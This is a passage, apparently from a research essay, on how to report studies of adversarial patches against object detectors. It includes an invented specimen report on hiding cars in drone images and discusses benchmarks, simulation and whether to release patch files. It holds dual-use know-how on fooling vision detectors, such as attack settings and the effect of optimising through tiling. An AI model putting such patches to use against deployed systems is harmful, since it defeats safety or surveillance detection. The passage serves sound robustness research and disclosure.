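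Resampling images accounts for only one source of randomness. Patch optimisation starts from a random pattern and training starts from random weights, so a claim about a design also needs several training runs, with a new patch optimised for each.

### A specimen report

This example describes an imaginary study of cars in drone images. All the numbers are invented.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
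| Target | One-stage detector, public weights with checksum, library version 3.2 |
| Reference | AP 0.81 on a public aerial test set, against a published 0.83 for the same design |
| Test images | 400 frames from 40 flights with 1,000 cars, none from the training flights |
| Image path | Patch pasted into the frame of 3,840 × 2,160 pixels, then tiling, with no resizing |
| Tiling | Tiles of 640 pixels, 20% overlap, merging of boxes that share over half the smaller box |
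| Thresholds | IoU 0.5, duplicate removal 0.6, confidence 0.35 (set on separate clean images for 0.2 false alarms per frame) |
| Attack | White-box, 2,000 steps of 0.01, best of five starts on separate images; doubling the steps hid four more cars |
| Patch | 16 pixels square at the network's input, 27% of the average car's box |
| Files | Code, weights, lossless patch images, every predicted box |

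| Condition | AP (95% interval) | Cars found, of 1,000 | False alarms per frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 0.88 (0.85–0.91) | 900 | 0.20 |
| Random noise | 0.82 (0.78–0.86) | 830 | 0.21 |
| Grey patch | 0.80 (0.76–0.84) | 810 | 0.21 |
| Patch optimised without the tiling step | 0.66 (0.60–0.71) | 640 | 0.28 |
| Patch optimised through tiling and merging | 0.41 (0.35–0.47) | 360 | 0.35 |

The study would also report that the detector found 351 cars under both the grey patch and the strongest patch, 459 only under the grey patch, 9 only under the strongest patch, and 181 under neither. Two more training runs, each with its own patch, gave APs under attack of 0.38 and 0.44.

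A reader can calculate nearly every measure in use from these figures. The strongest patch causes a relative drop of 53%, and the grey patch accounts for 17% of the AP points lost. The conditional success rate is 459 out of 810, or 57%. The score on the public test set is close to the published one, so poor training is an unlikely explanation.

The patch in the fourth row, which ignores the tiling, gives a relative drop of only 25%. A less careful study that tested only this patch might have made tiling look like a defence.

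The report takes about a page. Most entries are settings that the researchers had to choose before running the experiment. Only the controls, the reference score and the extra training runs need more computation.

### Objections

Any fixed benchmark goes out of date. The newest numbered YOLO model in PADetBench is YOLOv8, and more recent studies already attack YOLO26. Researchers can also tune their methods to a benchmark, sometimes unintentionally. In tests by Winter and colleagues, a YOLOv3 trained on images from Phantom Sponges scored 74.1 on clean images and 73.0 under that attack, but only 27.3 under OSFD. A benchmark whose only attack was Phantom Sponges would have made this detector look almost fully protected.

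The best response is to keep the reporting requirements constant while letting the attacks and detectors change. The items in the table apply to YOLO26 as well as to YOLOv3. Maintainers can add new attacks under a version number and keep one or two old detectors so that new results can be compared with earlier ones. They can also withhold some attacks and images from developers. Carlini and colleagues treat their checklist as a living document because they expect common errors to change. A claim about a defence still needs an attack designed against that defence, which no fixed list of attacks can supply.

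A harder problem is whether detectors respond to simulated images as they would to real ones. Lian and colleagues ask readers to guess which of several images are simulated, then reveal that all of them are. This shows that the graphics look realistic to people, but a detector may respond to details that people ignore. REAP is closer to real street conditions and compares 44 rendered patches with photographs of real ones. The comparison covers corner positions and pixel values, but not whether a detector misses the same signs in both.

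*Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) criticises physical tests as unsystematic and often limited to isolated successes. As a compromise, it proposes displaying each patch on a screen in front of a life-sized cardboard figure under controlled laboratory light, with a black screen and random noise as controls. This doesn't settle what would happen outdoors either, because a glowing screen differs from a printed shirt, but another laboratory could repeat the test.

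A simulator is most useful for comparisons in which only one thing changes, such as the angle or the pattern. Researchers can check how far the results carry over to real scenes by photographing a small set of them and rendering the same views, as in *AdvScene*. If the detector fails on the same views in both, the simulated results are more trustworthy. Otherwise, the study should limit its claims to the simulator.

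Strong baselines and repeated runs take computing time, which is hardest for small research groups to find. Lian and colleagues used 16 graphics cards for more than 8,000 evaluations. Most of the standard requires far less computing. A full evaluation on REAP takes about five hours or less on one graphics card, while optimising a separate patch for every sign took about a week. A control patch needs no optimisation, so adding one to that experiment would increase its computing time by about 3%. Using public weights also avoids training a baseline from scratch.

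Repeated training adds the most compute, since three runs, each with a new patch, need roughly three times as much as one. A group without enough compute can test one public detector and limit its conclusion to those weights. Careful reporting also saves other people's time. Carlini and colleagues note that in one review of published defences, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

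The last objection to releasing attack files is that they can help attackers. Printing a patch takes no skill, and Lian and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their benchmark. But if the files are withheld, other researchers have only the figures in a paper, which aren't enough for a proper test. Niederhut's tests of patterns copied from PDFs, for example, were inconclusive. A determined attacker can still use a published figure as a starting point.

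Releasing patches made on public detectors seems the better default, because anyone with the weights and the code could make a similar patch. But if a patch works against a product in use, the researchers should tell the manufacturer first and share the file only with people who need to check the result. They can still publish the predicted boxes and all the scores, which would let others verify the calculations without giving anyone a patch to print.
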